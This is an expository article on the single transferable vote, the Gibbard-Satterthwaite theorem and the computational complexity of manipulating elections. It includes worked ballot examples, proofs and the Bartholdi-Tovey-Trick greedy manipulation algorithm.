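# The Single Transferable Vote and the NP-hardness of finding a successful manipulation

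## How STV counts votes, and what it means for manipulation to be hard

The single transferable vote (STV) is a voting rule in which voters rank the candidates. When there is one seat to fill, officials remove the candidate with the fewest ballots, pass each of those ballots to its next choice, and repeat until one candidate is left. The public mostly knows this single-winner form as instant-runoff voting (IRV) or ranked-choice voting, but researchers who study how voters might manipulate it usually call it STV.

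Thomas Hare, a London barrister, publicised the idea of electing representatives from ranked ballots in 1857, and in 1865 he added the rule that trailing candidates are removed one after another (Tideman 1995, *The Single Transferable Vote*). Australia uses the single-winner form of STV to elect its House of Representatives, and Ireland uses it to elect its president (Carrasco, McLennan and colleagues 2025, *The Strategy of Single Transferable Vote*). FairVote's *Where is ranked choice voting used?* lists 49 American jurisdictions that, as of March 2026, used some form of ranked-choice voting or had adopted it for coming elections. Maine and Alaska use it statewide, and Alaskans voted to keep it in November 2026 by about 53.5% to 46.5%, according to unofficial figures (Percival 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*).

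When an election fills several seats, a candidate who reaches a quota of votes wins a seat, and the votes above the quota pass to those voters' next choices. A common quota for s seats and n votes is n/(s + 1), rounded down, plus one, which for a single seat is a bare majority. Ireland's Dáil, the Australian Senate and Malta's House of Representatives use this multi-seat version. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has used it continuously since 1941, according to the research group MGGG.

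Like nearly every voting rule for three or more candidates, STV sometimes rewards a voter for submitting a false ranking. This follows from the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s. In 1991 John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved that deciding whether one more ballot can elect a chosen candidate under STV is NP-complete, even with full knowledge of everyone else's ballots. No fast general method is known for any NP-complete problem. Researchers have argued ever since about how much this protects real elections.

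### The count

Take n voters who each rank all m candidates. A candidate's current score is the number of ballots on which that candidate is the highest-ranked of those still in the count. The count runs as follows:

1. Work out the current score of every remaining candidate.
2. Remove the candidate with the lowest current score.
3. If one candidate is left, that candidate wins. Otherwise return to step 1.

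Once a candidate is eliminated, each of that candidate's ballots counts for the highest remaining name on it, so transfers need no separate step. In *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang define the rule this way, as a series of m − 1 rounds.

Election laws add some details. Under the Maine Legislature's *Determination of winner in election for an office elected by ranked-choice voting*, a candidate ranked first on more than half of the ballots wins at once. This shortcut cannot change the result when every ballot is complete, because a candidate's score never falls while the candidate stays in, and a candidate who holds more than half of the ballots cannot come last. Some Maine voters also leave rankings blank, and their ballots drop out once every candidate they ranked has been eliminated. The standard mathematical model avoids this by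 assuming that every voter ranks all the candidates.

STV also needs a rule for breaking ties. In Maine, when two candidates tie for last place, officials draw lots and eliminate the candidate drawn. Ties that decide a large public election seem to be rare. A city council race in Portland, Maine, ended in a tie in November 2021, and the Sun Journal quoted Chris Hughes of the Ranked Choice Voting Center, who knew of no earlier case in more than 400 American ranked-choice elections. Such ties are more common in PrefLib, a public library of preference data. In 9.2% of its profiles (full sets of ballots), more than one candidate could win under STV, depending on how ties are broken, according to *Practical Algorithms for STV and Ranked Pairs with Parallel Universes Tiebreaking* (2018). For mathematical purposes, the simplest approach is to fix an order of the candidates in advance and use it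 to break every tie, so that a given set of ballots always produces the same winner.

### An election with eleven voters

Suppose there are three candidates, a, b and c, and eleven voters. Four voters rank the candidates a, b, c, three rank them b, c, a, and three rank them c, a, b. The eleventh voter's true ranking is b, c, a.

If the eleventh voter casts a sincere ballot (one that states the true ranking), the current scores are four for a, four for b and three for c, so c is eliminated. All three of c's ballots rank a second, so a beats b by 7 to 4, which is the eleventh voter's worst result.

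Suppose the eleventh voter ranks c first, then b, then a. The scores become four for a, three for b and four for c, so b is eliminated instead. All three of b's ballots pass to c, who beats a by 7 to 4. The voter's favourite, b, was going to lose anyway, and ranking c first gets the voter their second choice rather than their third.

The manipulation works because a's victory depends on the opponent. In a straight contest a beats b by 7 to 4, but c beats a by the same margin. The eleventh voter cannot make b win the final round but can decide whether a faces b or c there. Moving one ballot from b to c turns a one-vote lead for b into a one-vote lead for c. Carrasco and colleagues point out that no voter can gain by misreporting in the final round, since with two candidates left the best a ballot can do is support the one the voter prefers. Any gain has to come from changing who is eliminated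 earlier.

With three candidates there are only six possible ballots, so the eleventh voter's whole range of options fits in a small table.

| Eleventh ballot | Scores of a, b, c | Goes out first | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, c, a (sincere) | 4, 4, 3 | c | a, by 7 to 4 |
| b, a, c | 4, 4, 3 | c | a, by 7 to 4 |
| c, b, a | 4, 3, 4 | b | c, by 7 to 4 |
| c, a, b | 4, 3, 4 | b | c, by 7 to 4 |
| a, b, c | 5, 3, 3 | b or c (tie) | c by 6 to 5, or a by 8 to 3 |
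| a, c, b | 5, 3, 3 | b or c (tie) | c by 6 to 5, or a by 8 to 3 |

No ballot elects b. The voter might also get c elected by ranking a, their least favorite candidate, first. That would leave b and c tied for last, and c would win if the tie-break eliminated b. If ties are broken by lot, the voter has no reason to take this risk, since ranking c first guarantees that c wins.

### Manipulation by one voter and by a group

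A voter manipulates an election, as the eleventh voter did, by casting an insincere ballot that elects a candidate the voter truly prefers to the one a sincere ballot would elect. Let P be the profile of ballots in which this voter is sincere, and f(P) the winner. The voter can manipulate at P if replacing the sincere ballot with another gives a profile P′ such that the voter ranks f(P′) above f(P). The word "manipulation" implies no blame here. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, use it as a technical term and say that one may doubt whether strategic voting is manipulative in the everyday sense. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can gain in this way, whatever the ballots. One example is enough to show that a rule is not strategy-proof, so the eleven-voter example shows that STV is not.

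Coalitional manipulation is manipulation by a group of voters who choose their ballots together and all prefer the new winner. A group can succeed where none of its members could succeed alone. If every number in the example is tripled, 12 voters rank a, b, c, another 12 rank b, c, a, and 9 rank c, a, b. With sincere ballots, a and b have 12 votes each, c is eliminated with 9, and a wins. If one of b's supporters switches to c, b has 11 votes and c has 10, so c is still eliminated and a still wins. If two switch, b has 10 and c has 11, so b is eliminated and c beats a by 21 to 12.

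A group can also defeat its own candidate by casting too many false ballots. Carrasco and colleagues describe an electorate which, scaled to 100 voters, has 40 who rank c first, 30 who rank a, b, c, 15 who rank b, a, c and 15 who rank b, c, a. Candidates a and b tie for last place with 30 votes each. If a is eliminated, b beats c by 60 to 40. If b is eliminated, c beats a by 55 to 45. Supporters of c therefore want a to survive, and one of them can ensure this by ranking a first. But that ballot still counts for a in the last round. If four of c's supporters rank a first, c still wins by 51 to 49. If six do, a wins by 51 to 49. The group therefore has to agree on how many members will cast false ballots, as well as on how to fill them in.

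Bartholdi and Orlin study the difficulty of manipulation through a yes-or-no question called Effective Preference: given everyone else's ballots, can a voter cast a ballot that makes a particular candidate win? The answer does not depend on the voter's true ranking. In the eleven-voter election, the answer is yes for a and c and no for b, although a win for a requires no manipulation because the sincere ballot already elects a. A voter who can answer Effective Preference can easily find out whether manipulation would help. As Conitzer and Walsh observe, it is enough to ask the question about each candidate in turn. The voter starts with the favourite, works down, and stops at the first yes, after at most m questions. In the coalition version, the number of manipulators is given, and the question is whether they can fill in their ballots so that the chosen candidate wins.

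Effective Preference assumes that the voter knows every other ballot, which is rarely true. Endriss (2009), in the lecture slides *Complexity of Voting*, describes the assumption as deliberately unrealistic, because the result is stronger if finding a good ballot is intractable even for a voter with perfect information.

### Trying every ballot and checking one

The eleventh voter had six ballots to try because there were three candidates. With m candidates, there are m! = m × (m − 1) × … × 2 × 1 possible ballots. For 20 candidates, that is about 2.4 billion billion. A computer that ran a billion STV counts every second would take 77 years to try them all. With 25 candidates, it would take about 490 million years.

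Checking one ballot takes little work by comparison. A program adds it to the others and runs the count, which has m − 1 rounds. In each round it reads at most m names on each of the n ballots, so the whole count takes at most n × m × (m − 1) reads. With 10,000 voters, the maximum is 3.8 million reads for 20 candidates and six million for 25, which is trivial for a computer.

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much computation they require, makes this contrast precise. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input size. The STV count runs in polynomial time, but trying every ballot does not, because m! outgrows every fixed power of m. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, and theorists conventionally treat these as the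 tractable ones. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, add that practical experience supports this convention.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers can be checked in polynomial time. The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial", and every problem in P is also in NP. A standard example is deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two parts with equal sums. Finding such a split for 14, 19, 23, 29, 31 and 42 takes some trial and error, but anyone shown the answer, 14 + 23 + 42 and 19 + 29 + 31, can check it by adding up each part.

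Effective Preference is in NP for the same reason. If the answer is "yes", some ballot elects the chosen candidate, and that ballot is the evidence. Anyone can check it in polynomial time by adding it to the other ballots and running the count. Nothing similar is available for a "no" answer, but membership in NP does not require short evidence for those. Six rows were enough to show that no ballot elects b in the eleven-voter election, but the same table for 20 candidates would have 2.4 billion billion rows.

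The argument relies on a fixed way of breaking ties. Without one, finding the candidates who could win an STV election under some way of breaking ties is NP-hard even when there is no manipulator, as *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* (2025) notes. With a fixed order, the count is quick. Manipulation, however, is hard under any tie-breaking method, according to Conitzer and Walsh, because we can prove this using only elections in which ties never occur.

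### What "NP-hard" promises

NP includes the easy problems too, so being in NP does not make a problem hard. A huge number of possible ballots does not make it hard either. Under the Borda count, where candidates earn points for each place on a ballot, a voter also has m! rankings to choose from, yet a fast algorithm finds a winning one whenever one exists. A proof that a problem is hard has to rule out every fast algorithm, and the standard way to do this is by reduction.

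A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a polynomial-time translation that turns each instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. A fast method for Y then gives a fast method for X, because one can translate an instance of X and solve the result. So if X has no fast method, neither does Y. To prove manipulation hard, one must translate a problem already known to be hard into instances of the manipulation problem. Translating in the other direction would show only that manipulation is no harder than that problem.

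A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Reductions can be chained, so reducing one NP-complete problem to a new problem is enough to prove the new problem NP-hard. For STV manipulation, Bartholdi and Orlin reduced from exact cover by 3-sets, which asks whether some of the triples in a given list cover every element exactly once.

If P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, then no algorithm can solve every instance of Effective Preference in polynomial time. If they are the same, a polynomial-time algorithm exists for this problem and every other problem in NP.

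Even if P ≠ NP, NP-hardness only guarantees that manipulation is hard in the worst case. Every correct algorithm has families of elections on which its running time outgrows every polynomial, but the theorem doesn't show how common they are or whether real elections resemble them. The theorem also concerns how running time grows with the size of the election, so it has little bearing on an election of one particular size. If the number of candidates is fixed at five, for example, there are 120 possible ballots however many people vote, and trying them all takes polynomial time. A voter also doesn't need a general method, since the eleventh voter only had to notice that c could beat a.

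Bartholdi and colleagues, who had proved a similar result for a different voting rule two years before the STV theorem, conceded that few elections might be hard to manipulate in practice, and that effective shortcuts might exist even for an NP-complete problem. They compared the problem to cryptography, where a code should be dependably hard to break and not just hard in the worst case. They wanted a similar guarantee for voting but thought the complexity theory of the time could not provide one, so they relied on the general experience that NP-hard problems are difficult to solve.

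## The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, 1973 to 1975

The difficulty of manipulation would matter little if some acceptable voting rule never rewarded a false ballot. Writers on elections had known about false ballots for centuries but mostly set the problem aside. Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the Borda count in the eighteenth century, answered critics with "My scheme is only intended for honest men" (Menton and Singh, 2018, *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions*). In 1961 Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson wrote that a voting procedure immune to strategic votes seemed unlikely to exist. They proved this only for a narrower class of "majority games", according to Vlek (2009), in *Manipulation of voting schemes*.

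In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, the philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973) confirmed the conjecture for every significant voting system that does not involve chance. The economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the same theorem in his 1973 doctoral thesis and published it in 1975.

### The statement

Suppose a rule f deterministically picks exactly one winner from any profile of n strict rankings of m candidates, and at least three candidates are possible winners (each wins at some profile). If f is strategy-proof, then it is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed voter's favourite among the possible winners wins at every profile.

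Conversely, a dictatorial rule cannot be manipulated, because the dictator gets the best available result by voting sincerely and nobody else's ballot has any effect. A dictator must get their way whatever ballots the others submit, so a voter whose favourite happens to win is not necessarily one. No real election comes close to having a dictator, so in practice the theorem means that any ordinary rule with three or more possible winners can be manipulated at some profile.

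### What happens when a condition is dropped

With two candidates, majority rule is strategy-proof, because a vote for the candidate one likes less can only help that candidate. The number of possible winners matters, not the number of candidates listed. A rule that holds a majority vote between two fixed candidates and ignores the rest is strategy-proof however many others are on the ballot. *The Geometry of Manipulation*, a later paper on the theorem, points out that dictatorships and suitable two-outcome rules are immune to manipulation, so the theorem needs both exceptions.

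The theorem also requires that voters be free to hold any ranking. Rankings are instead restricted to be single-peaked if the candidates can be ordered from left to right so that each voter, comparing two candidates on the same side of their favourite, prefers the nearer one. With an odd number of voters, the median-voter rule orders the voters by their favourites and elects the middle voter's favourite. Endriss (2011), in *Strategic Manipulation*, gives a short proof that this rule is strategy-proof for such rankings. If a voter's favourite lies to the right of the winner, naming the winner or anyone to its right as their favourite leaves the median unchanged, while naming someone to the left either leaves it unchanged or moves it further left, which is worse for this voter.

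Single-peaked rankings make a strategy-proof rule possible, but they do not make STV strategy-proof. Suppose a, b and c lie on a line in that order, and four voters rank them a > b > c, three rank them b > c > a, and four rank them c > b > a. The median-voter rule elects b. Under STV, b is eliminated first with three votes, and c beats a by 7 to 4. If one of a's supporters ranks b first instead, a has three votes, and b and c have four each. Then a is eliminated and b beats c by 7 to 4, a result that supporter prefers to c winning.

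Election officials also cannot make voters' preferences single-peaked. Conitzer and Walsh observe that rejecting every ballot that is not single-peaked would only force voters with other preferences to misreport them. Some restrictions do not help. *Strategy-proofness on the Non-Paretian Subdomain* (Campbell and Kelly, 2015) shows that a strategy-proof rule with at least three possible winners is still dictatorial when the only profiles allowed are those in which no candidate is unanimously preferred to another.

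A voting rule can also avoid manipulation by using chance. Officials could draw one ballot at random and elect its first choice. No voter could gain by lying, since a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then its first choice wins. But a candidate whom 99 of 100 voters rank last would win with probability 1/100 if the remaining voter ranked that candidate first. Officials could also draw two candidates at random and hold a majority vote between them.

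Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that every strategy-proof voting rule that uses chance is a lottery over rules in which only one voter can affect the result and rules in which only two candidates can win. "Strategy-proof" needs a new definition here, because a ranking alone does not determine how a voter compares lotteries. In an example from Conitzer and Walsh, a voter who ranks a, b, c and values them at 3, 2 and 0 prefers b to an even chance of a or c. With values of 3, 1 and 0, the voter has the same ranking but prefers the even chance. Under Gibbard's definition, a rule is strategy-proof only if the sincere ballot is best on average for every set of values that fits the ranking. Breaking STV's ties by lot does not make it strategy-proof, since the manipulation in the earlier eleven-voter example involved no tie.

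A rule might also return a set of tied winners without breaking the tie. Some such rules are strategy-proof, given suitable assumptions about how voters compare sets. Filling a single seat, though, requires choosing one winner from the set. Conitzer and Walsh point out that the 1973 theorem applies again if the method of choosing is fixed, and the 1977 theorem applies if it is random.

A similar impossibility holds for rules that produce a full ranking of the candidates instead of a winner. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) shows that, with at least five candidates and an even number of voters, no such rule is strategy-proof if it treats all voters equally and places x above y whenever every voter does. The proof uses a computer search for the base cases and extends them by induction.

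### A proof in which one candidate climbs the ballots

In *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, Reny (2001) gives a short proof that derives two properties from strategy-proofness and then uses them to find the dictator.

Under a strategy-proof rule, the way voters rank candidates who can never win does not affect the result. Suppose two profiles agree on how every voter ranks the possible winners, but the rule elects a different candidate at each. If we change the ballots from the first profile to the second, one voter at a time, at some point a single voter's change replaces one possible winner with another. Both of that voter's ballots put these two candidates in the same order, so a voter whose true ranking is one of the ballots would gain by casting the other, which a strategy-proof rule does not allow. We can therefore strike the candidates who can never win from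 every ballot and assume that every remaining candidate can win.

The first property is monotonicity. If a wins, and voters then change their ballots so that no candidate overtakes a on any ballot, a must still win. To see why, suppose one voter makes such a change, from ballot L to ballot L′, and the winner changes from a to b. If L ranks b above a, a voter whose true ranking is L gains by casting L′. If L ranks a above b, then so does L′, because b has not overtaken a, and a voter whose true ranking is L′ gains by casting L. Either way, the rule is not strategy-proof. The result extends to any number of voters by changing their ballots one at a time.

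The second property is unanimity, which means that a candidate whom every voter ranks first wins. Each candidate a wins at some profile. If every voter in that profile moves a to the top of their ballot, a still wins by monotonicity. Reordering the candidates below a doesn't move anyone above a, so a wins however the voters rank the others. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) also includes the converse, that a monotonic and unanimous rule is strategy-proof and lets every candidate win at some profile.

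Now suppose there are three candidates and every voter ranks them a, c, b, so a wins by unanimity. We then raise b one place at a time to the top of voter 1's ballot, then voter 2's, and so on. a keeps winning as long as b stays below a on the ballot being changed. When b passes a, the winner must be a or b. If it were c, we could undo the swap without moving any candidate above c, so c, not a, would have won before the swap.

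Once b is at the top of every ballot, b wins. So for some voter k, moving b above a on k's ballot changes the winner from a to b. Profiles 1 and 2 in the table show the ballots just before and after that move.

| Profile | Voters before k | Voter k | Voters after k | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, a, c | a, b, c | a, c, b | a |
| 2 | b, a, c | b, a, c | a, c, b | b |
| 3 | b, c, a | b, a, c | c, a, b | b |
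| 4 | b, c, a | a, b, c | c, a, b | a |
| 5 | c, b, a | a, c, b | c, a, b | a |
| 6 | c, b, a | a, c, b | c, b, a | a |

The remaining winners follow one by one:

- From profile 2 to profile 3, the other voters move a below c. Nobody overtakes b, so b still wins.
- From profile 3 to profile 4, voter k swaps a and b, so the winner is a or b. If b won at profile 4, b would also win at profile 1, since nobody overtakes b between those two profiles. But a wins at profile 1, so a must win at profile 4.
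- From profile 4 to profile 5, c moves above b on some ballots. Nobody overtakes a, so a still wins.
- From profile 5 to profile 6, the voters after k swap a and b, so the winner is again a or b. Every voter now ranks c above b. If b won, b would still win after every voter moved c to the top, which would contradict unanimity. So a wins.

At profile 6, a wins even though everyone except voter k ranks a last. The other voters can change their ballots in any way without moving a candidate from below a to above it, and voter k can rearrange the candidates below a. So a wins whenever voter k ranks a first.

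By the same argument, every candidate has a voter who can elect that candidate by ranking them first. These must all be the same voter, because if one voter could always elect a and another b, the rule would have two winners when the first ranked a first and the second ranked b first. Voter k is therefore a dictator. With more than three candidates, we can put the extra ones directly below c on every ballot and leave the rest of the argument unchanged.

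### How Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved it

Gibbard's original proof used Arrow's theorem, which Kenneth Arrow had published about two decades earlier. Arrow considered rules that combine voters' rankings into one collective ranking. Suppose such a rule ranks x above y whenever every voter does, and its ordering of x and y depends only on how each voter orders those two. Arrow proved that if there are at least three candidates, the rule must be dictatorial, meaning that there is one voter whose preference between any two candidates always becomes the collective preference.

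Gibbard worked with game forms, in which each person chooses a strategy and the strategies together determine the outcome, with chance playing no part. Game forms are more general than voting rules because the strategies need not be rankings. Voters could instead score the candidates or list the ones they approve of. A strategy is dominant for someone if it does at least as well for them as any other, whatever everyone else does. Gibbard proved that if everyone has a dominant strategy whatever their preferences, and at least three outcomes are possible, then one person can force any outcome. A strategy-proof voting rule is the special case in which a sincere ranking is always a dominant strategy.

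The theorem connects to Arrow's because a strategy-proof rule can be used to build a collective ranking. To compare x and y, we move both to the top of every ballot, keeping each voter's order between them, and list the other candidates below in the same fixed order on every ballot. If x now wins, we rank x above y. The result depends only on how voters order x and y, as Arrow's theorem requires.

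These comparisons must also fit together into a ranking. Suppose x beats y and y beats z. Move all three to the top of every ballot in the same way. One of them must win, because every voter prefers all three to everyone else. The winner would also beat each of the other two in a separate comparison, because moving the third candidate down puts nobody new above the winner on any ballot. Since x beats y and y beats z, neither y nor z can win. So x wins and therefore beats z. By Arrow's theorem, the collective ranking has a dictator, and the same voter is a dictator for the original voting rule.

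Satterthwaite's proof did not use Arrow's theorem. Eichinger (2009), in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow’s Conditions*, describes it as an induction that starts with one voter and three candidates. Each added voter has six possible ballots, and each ballot fixes a rule for the other voters. If the rule for all the voters is strategy-proof, so are these six rules, and by the induction hypothesis each has either a dictator or a candidate who can never win. Satterthwaite went through the ways of combining six such rules and discarded those that the new voter could manipulate. In every remaining combination, the rule for all the voters also had a dictator or a candidate who could never win. A further induction increases the number of candidates.

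Satterthwaite wrote the 1975 paper after reading Gibbard's proof. The paper's later sections set out a correspondence between strategy-proof voting rules and collective rankings that meet Arrow's conditions. Satterthwaite saw this as a new justification for those conditions, which can look arbitrary on their own. Reny later showed how close Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem are by printing their proofs in parallel columns, with nearly the same argument in each.

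### Applying the theorem to STV

STV with a fixed tie-breaking order satisfies all the theorem's conditions. It uses no chance, accepts every profile of complete rankings and produces one winner. Any candidate can win, since one whom every voter ranks first is elected.

STV is also not dictatorial if there are at least two voters. With three or more, everyone else can outvote any single voter by agreeing on a first choice. With two voters who have different favourites, each favourite reaches the final round with one vote, and the tie-break decides. If the voters swap ballots, the same candidate wins, so neither voter always gets their way.

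STV therefore has a manipulable profile for every election size with at least three candidates and at least two voters, whatever the tie-breaking order. A single example can show this for only one size. Any other deterministic rule that lets at least three candidates win and has no dictator is also manipulable, so switching to one would not fix the problem.

We can use the proof to find a profile where STV is manipulable. Take three candidates and eleven voters, and break ties alphabetically. As we raise b on one ballot after another, b first wins on reaching the top of the sixth, so k = 6. At profile 4, five voters rank b, c, a, one ranks a, b, c, and five rank c, a, b. Under a strategy-proof rule, a would have to win here, but STV eliminates a first, with one vote, and b then beats c by 6 to 5.

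So STV violates monotonicity somewhere between profiles 4 and 1, and the violation lets some voter gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the voters who rank c, a, b switch to a, c, b one at a time. After the first switch, b still wins. After the second, a and c tie for last with three votes each, the tie-break eliminates c, and a beats b by 6 to 5. The second voter to switch therefore gets their second choice, a, instead of their last, b.

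### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that at least one manipulable profile exists, but not that such profiles are common. With three candidates and eleven voters there are 6^11, or about 363 million, profiles, and the theorem would hold even if only one of them were manipulable. Later versions, including one by Friedgut, Keller and colleagues for three candidates, put a lower bound on how common manipulable profiles are.

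The theorem also does not establish how many voters must act together to change the winner of a particular election. If every elimination in an STV count is decided by thousands of votes, only a large group could do so.

Under a strategy-proof rule, a voter doesn't need to know how others will vote, because a sincere ballot is always best. Under other rules, a false ballot that helps against one set of ballots may backfire against another. In the single-peaked example, one of a's supporters gained by ranking b first. If b's three supporters had ranked a rather than c second, sincere ballots would have elected a by 7 to 4, and the same false ballot would have elected b, a worse result for the supporter who cast it.

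This is one reason to expect less manipulation in practice than the theorem permits. Vlek also mentions integrity, since some voters may not want to lie even when it would help them. But if only well-informed voters can manipulate successfully, they gain influence that other voters lose. Conitzer and Walsh count this among the harms of manipulation, along with the effort voters waste on strategy and the loss of reliable information about how popular the losing candidates are.

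The theorem does not address how hard it is to find a successful false ballot. Someone following the proof can construct a manipulable profile for a given rule, but they choose everyone's ballots, whereas a real voter has to respond to the ballots other people cast. The theorem applies equally to a rule under which a computer could find the right response in a second and one under which every known method might take centuries.

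## Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989: rules for which a manipulating ballot is easy to find

A voting rule that voters can manipulate in principle might still be safe in practice if working out the right false ballot takes too long. Conitzer and Walsh credit this idea to Bartholdi and colleagues, and a subfield of voting theory has grown out of it. Hannu Nurmi had suggested in 1986 that rules be compared by how much a manipulator has to know about the other ballots. Bartholdi and colleagues instead assumed that the manipulator already has perfect information about those ballots, and asked how long it takes to process.

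Difficulty is measured by the time a computer needs to find a manipulating ballot, because a rule that only confuses people would offer little protection against a voter with a good program. Faliszewski and Procaccia, in *AI's War on Manipulation*, point out that software agents also hold elections among themselves, and that these agents have the patience and computing power to analyse an election thoroughly and no moral obligation to vote honestly.

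The proposal also requires that the winner be easy to compute, because a rule that may prevent manipulation can also prevent election officials from finding the winner. Some rules fail this requirement, including the one that Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) devised in the nineteenth century. In a separate 1989 paper, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that finding the winner under Dodgson's rule is NP-hard.

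Bartholdi and colleagues presented their main result as a counterpart to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. They summarize that theorem as stating that no rule is at once single-valued (always electing exactly one candidate), non-dictatorial and non-manipulable, leaving out the condition that at least three candidates can win. Their own theorem states that there is a single-valued, non-dictatorial rule that is "easy to compute, but computationally difficult to manipulate". The two theorems are compatible because this rule is still manipulable at some profiles.

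Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick considered the objection that hard cases might be rare, and replied that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem has the same weakness. Another objection was that the theorem should really lead researchers to study elections as strategic games. The three agreed that such study matters but thought their result weakened this particular reason for it.

### The greedy algorithm

According to Faliszewski and Procaccia, the three wanted to show that manipulation is hard, but their first result was that for many rules it is easy. They gave a short algorithm that answers Effective Preference for these rules and, when the answer is yes, produces the ballot. Call the candidate the voter wants to elect p. Given p and everyone else's ballots, the algorithm works as follows:

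1. Put p at the top of the ballot.
2. Go to the next empty position and look for an unplaced candidate who could go there without preventing p from winning.
3. If there is such a candidate, write the name in. If there are several, any of them will do.
4. If there is none, stop and report that no ballot elects p.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the ballot is full.

Computer scientists call such an algorithm greedy because it takes whatever works at each step and never goes back to revise a choice.

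Procaccia, Singh and de Raaij (2026), in *Strategic Manipulation in Elections*, give an example using the Borda count. There are four candidates, and a ballot gives them 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from top to bottom. Two voters have ranked the candidates b, a, c, d, so b has 6 points, a has 4, c has 2 and d has none. The third voter's true ranking is a, b, c, d. If this voter votes sincerely, b beats a by 8 points to 7.

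The third voter runs the algorithm with *a* as *p*. Ranking *a* first brings its final total to 7 points. Suppose *a* loses any tie, so every other candidate must finish with fewer than 7 for *a* to win.

| Position | b's total if placed here | c's total | d's total | Algorithm places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second (2 points) | 8 | 4 | 2 | c |
| Third (1 point) | 7 | already placed | 1 | d |
| Fourth (0 points) | 6 | already placed | already placed | b |

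The resulting ballot is a, c, d, b, and a wins by 7 points to 6. Placing d second instead of c would have worked equally well.

If the voter asks for a ballot that elects c, the algorithm puts c first, which gives c 5 points in total, and d second. It then stops and reports failure, because a would tie with c on 5 points if placed third, and b would have 7 if placed there instead. No ballot can elect c, since b already has 6 points from the other two voters.

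### Why the algorithm works

Keep everyone else's ballots fixed, and let S(L, x) be candidate x's final score when the manipulator casts ballot L. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that the algorithm always gives the right answer if the rule has a score function with two properties:

- It is responsive, meaning that the candidate with the highest score wins.
- It is monotone, meaning that if every candidate below x on L is also below x on L′, then S(L′, x) ≥ S(L, x).

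Under a monotone score function, x's score depends on which candidates are below x but not on their order. If L and L′ have the same candidates below x, the condition applies in both directions, so the two scores must be equal. The algorithm can therefore carry out step 2 before the ballot is complete. When it tries x in the next position, the candidates below x will be exactly the ones it has not yet placed, so it can compute x's final score. It knows p's final score from the start because all the other candidates are below p.

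If the algorithm fills the whole ballot, nobody on it outscores p, so p wins. The only possible mistake is to stop too early, when some ballot L′ would have elected p. Suppose this happens, and let U be the set of candidates not yet placed. One member of U is higher on L′ than the rest of U; call this candidate u. Now complete the unfinished ballot by putting u in the next position and the rest of U below in any order, and call the result L. Then:

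- S(L, p) ≥ S(L′, p), because p is at the top of L and so has everyone below.
- S(L′, p) ≥ S(L′, u), because p wins when the manipulator casts L′.
- S(L′, u) ≥ S(L, u), because the only candidates below u on L are the other members of U, and they are all below u on L′ too.

Together these give S(L, p) ≥ S(L, u). So the algorithm could have put u in the next position, which contradicts its having stopped.

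With 20 candidates, the algorithm needs at most 19 + 18 + … + 1 = 190 tests, while trying every ballot would mean checking about 2.4 billion billion. Each test takes polynomial time if the scores can be computed in polynomial time.

The proof above counts a tie for first place as a success for p, as the 1989 paper does. Obraztsova, Elkind and Hazon observe in *Ties Matter* that the algorithm also works with any fixed tie-breaking order. In that case, a candidate who would lose a tie to p may equal p's score, but one who would win the tie must stay below it.

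### Rules the algorithm can manipulate

Bartholdi and colleagues list four well-known rules with suitable score functions:

- Under plurality, the score is the number of voters who rank the candidate first. The algorithm is hardly necessary here, since the voter only has to check whether ranking p first is enough.
- Under the Borda count, a ballot gives each candidate one point for every candidate below them, so having more candidates below can only help.
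- Under maximin, each candidate is compared with every other in turn, and the score is the smallest number of voters who prefer the candidate in any of these comparisons.
- Under Copeland's rule, the score is the number of head-to-head majority contests the candidate wins minus the number they lose.

For maximin and Copeland, a ballot helps x against exactly those candidates below x, so both scores are monotone.

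Under Copeland's rule, the useful false ballot need not be obvious. Procaccia and colleagues give an example with five candidates and five voters, using a version of the rule that counts only wins. One voter ranks the candidates a, b, c, d, e, another ranks them b, a, d, e, c, and two others rank them e, c, b, a, d. The fifth voter wants a to win. With a at the top of the fifth ballot, a beats c, d and e but still loses to b by 3 to 2. On the other four ballots, b already has enough votes to beat d and is tied with c and e. If the fifth voter ranks b second, b wins all four contests and the election. The algorithm instead produces the ballot a, c, d, e, b, which makes b lose to c and e. Candidate a then wins the election with three wins to b's two.

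Combining these rules does not make a manipulating ballot harder to find. Bartholdi and colleagues give a deliberately complicated example, the sum of 1/3 of the Borda score, 1/5 of the Copeland score and 2/7 of the maximin score. Each part is monotone, so the sum is too, and the same algorithm works. It also works when a rule uses one of these scores to break ties in another.

### A tie-break from chess

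Bartholdi and colleagues proved that one rule, second-order Copeland, is hard to manipulate. It elects the candidate with the highest Copeland score and, if several candidates tie, chooses the one whose defeated opponents have the largest total Copeland score. The international and United States chess federations used this tie-break or something close to it because it rewards players for beating strong opponents. If a fixed order breaks any remaining ties, the rule always produces a single winner. It also treats all voters equally and elects any candidate who beats every other head to head.

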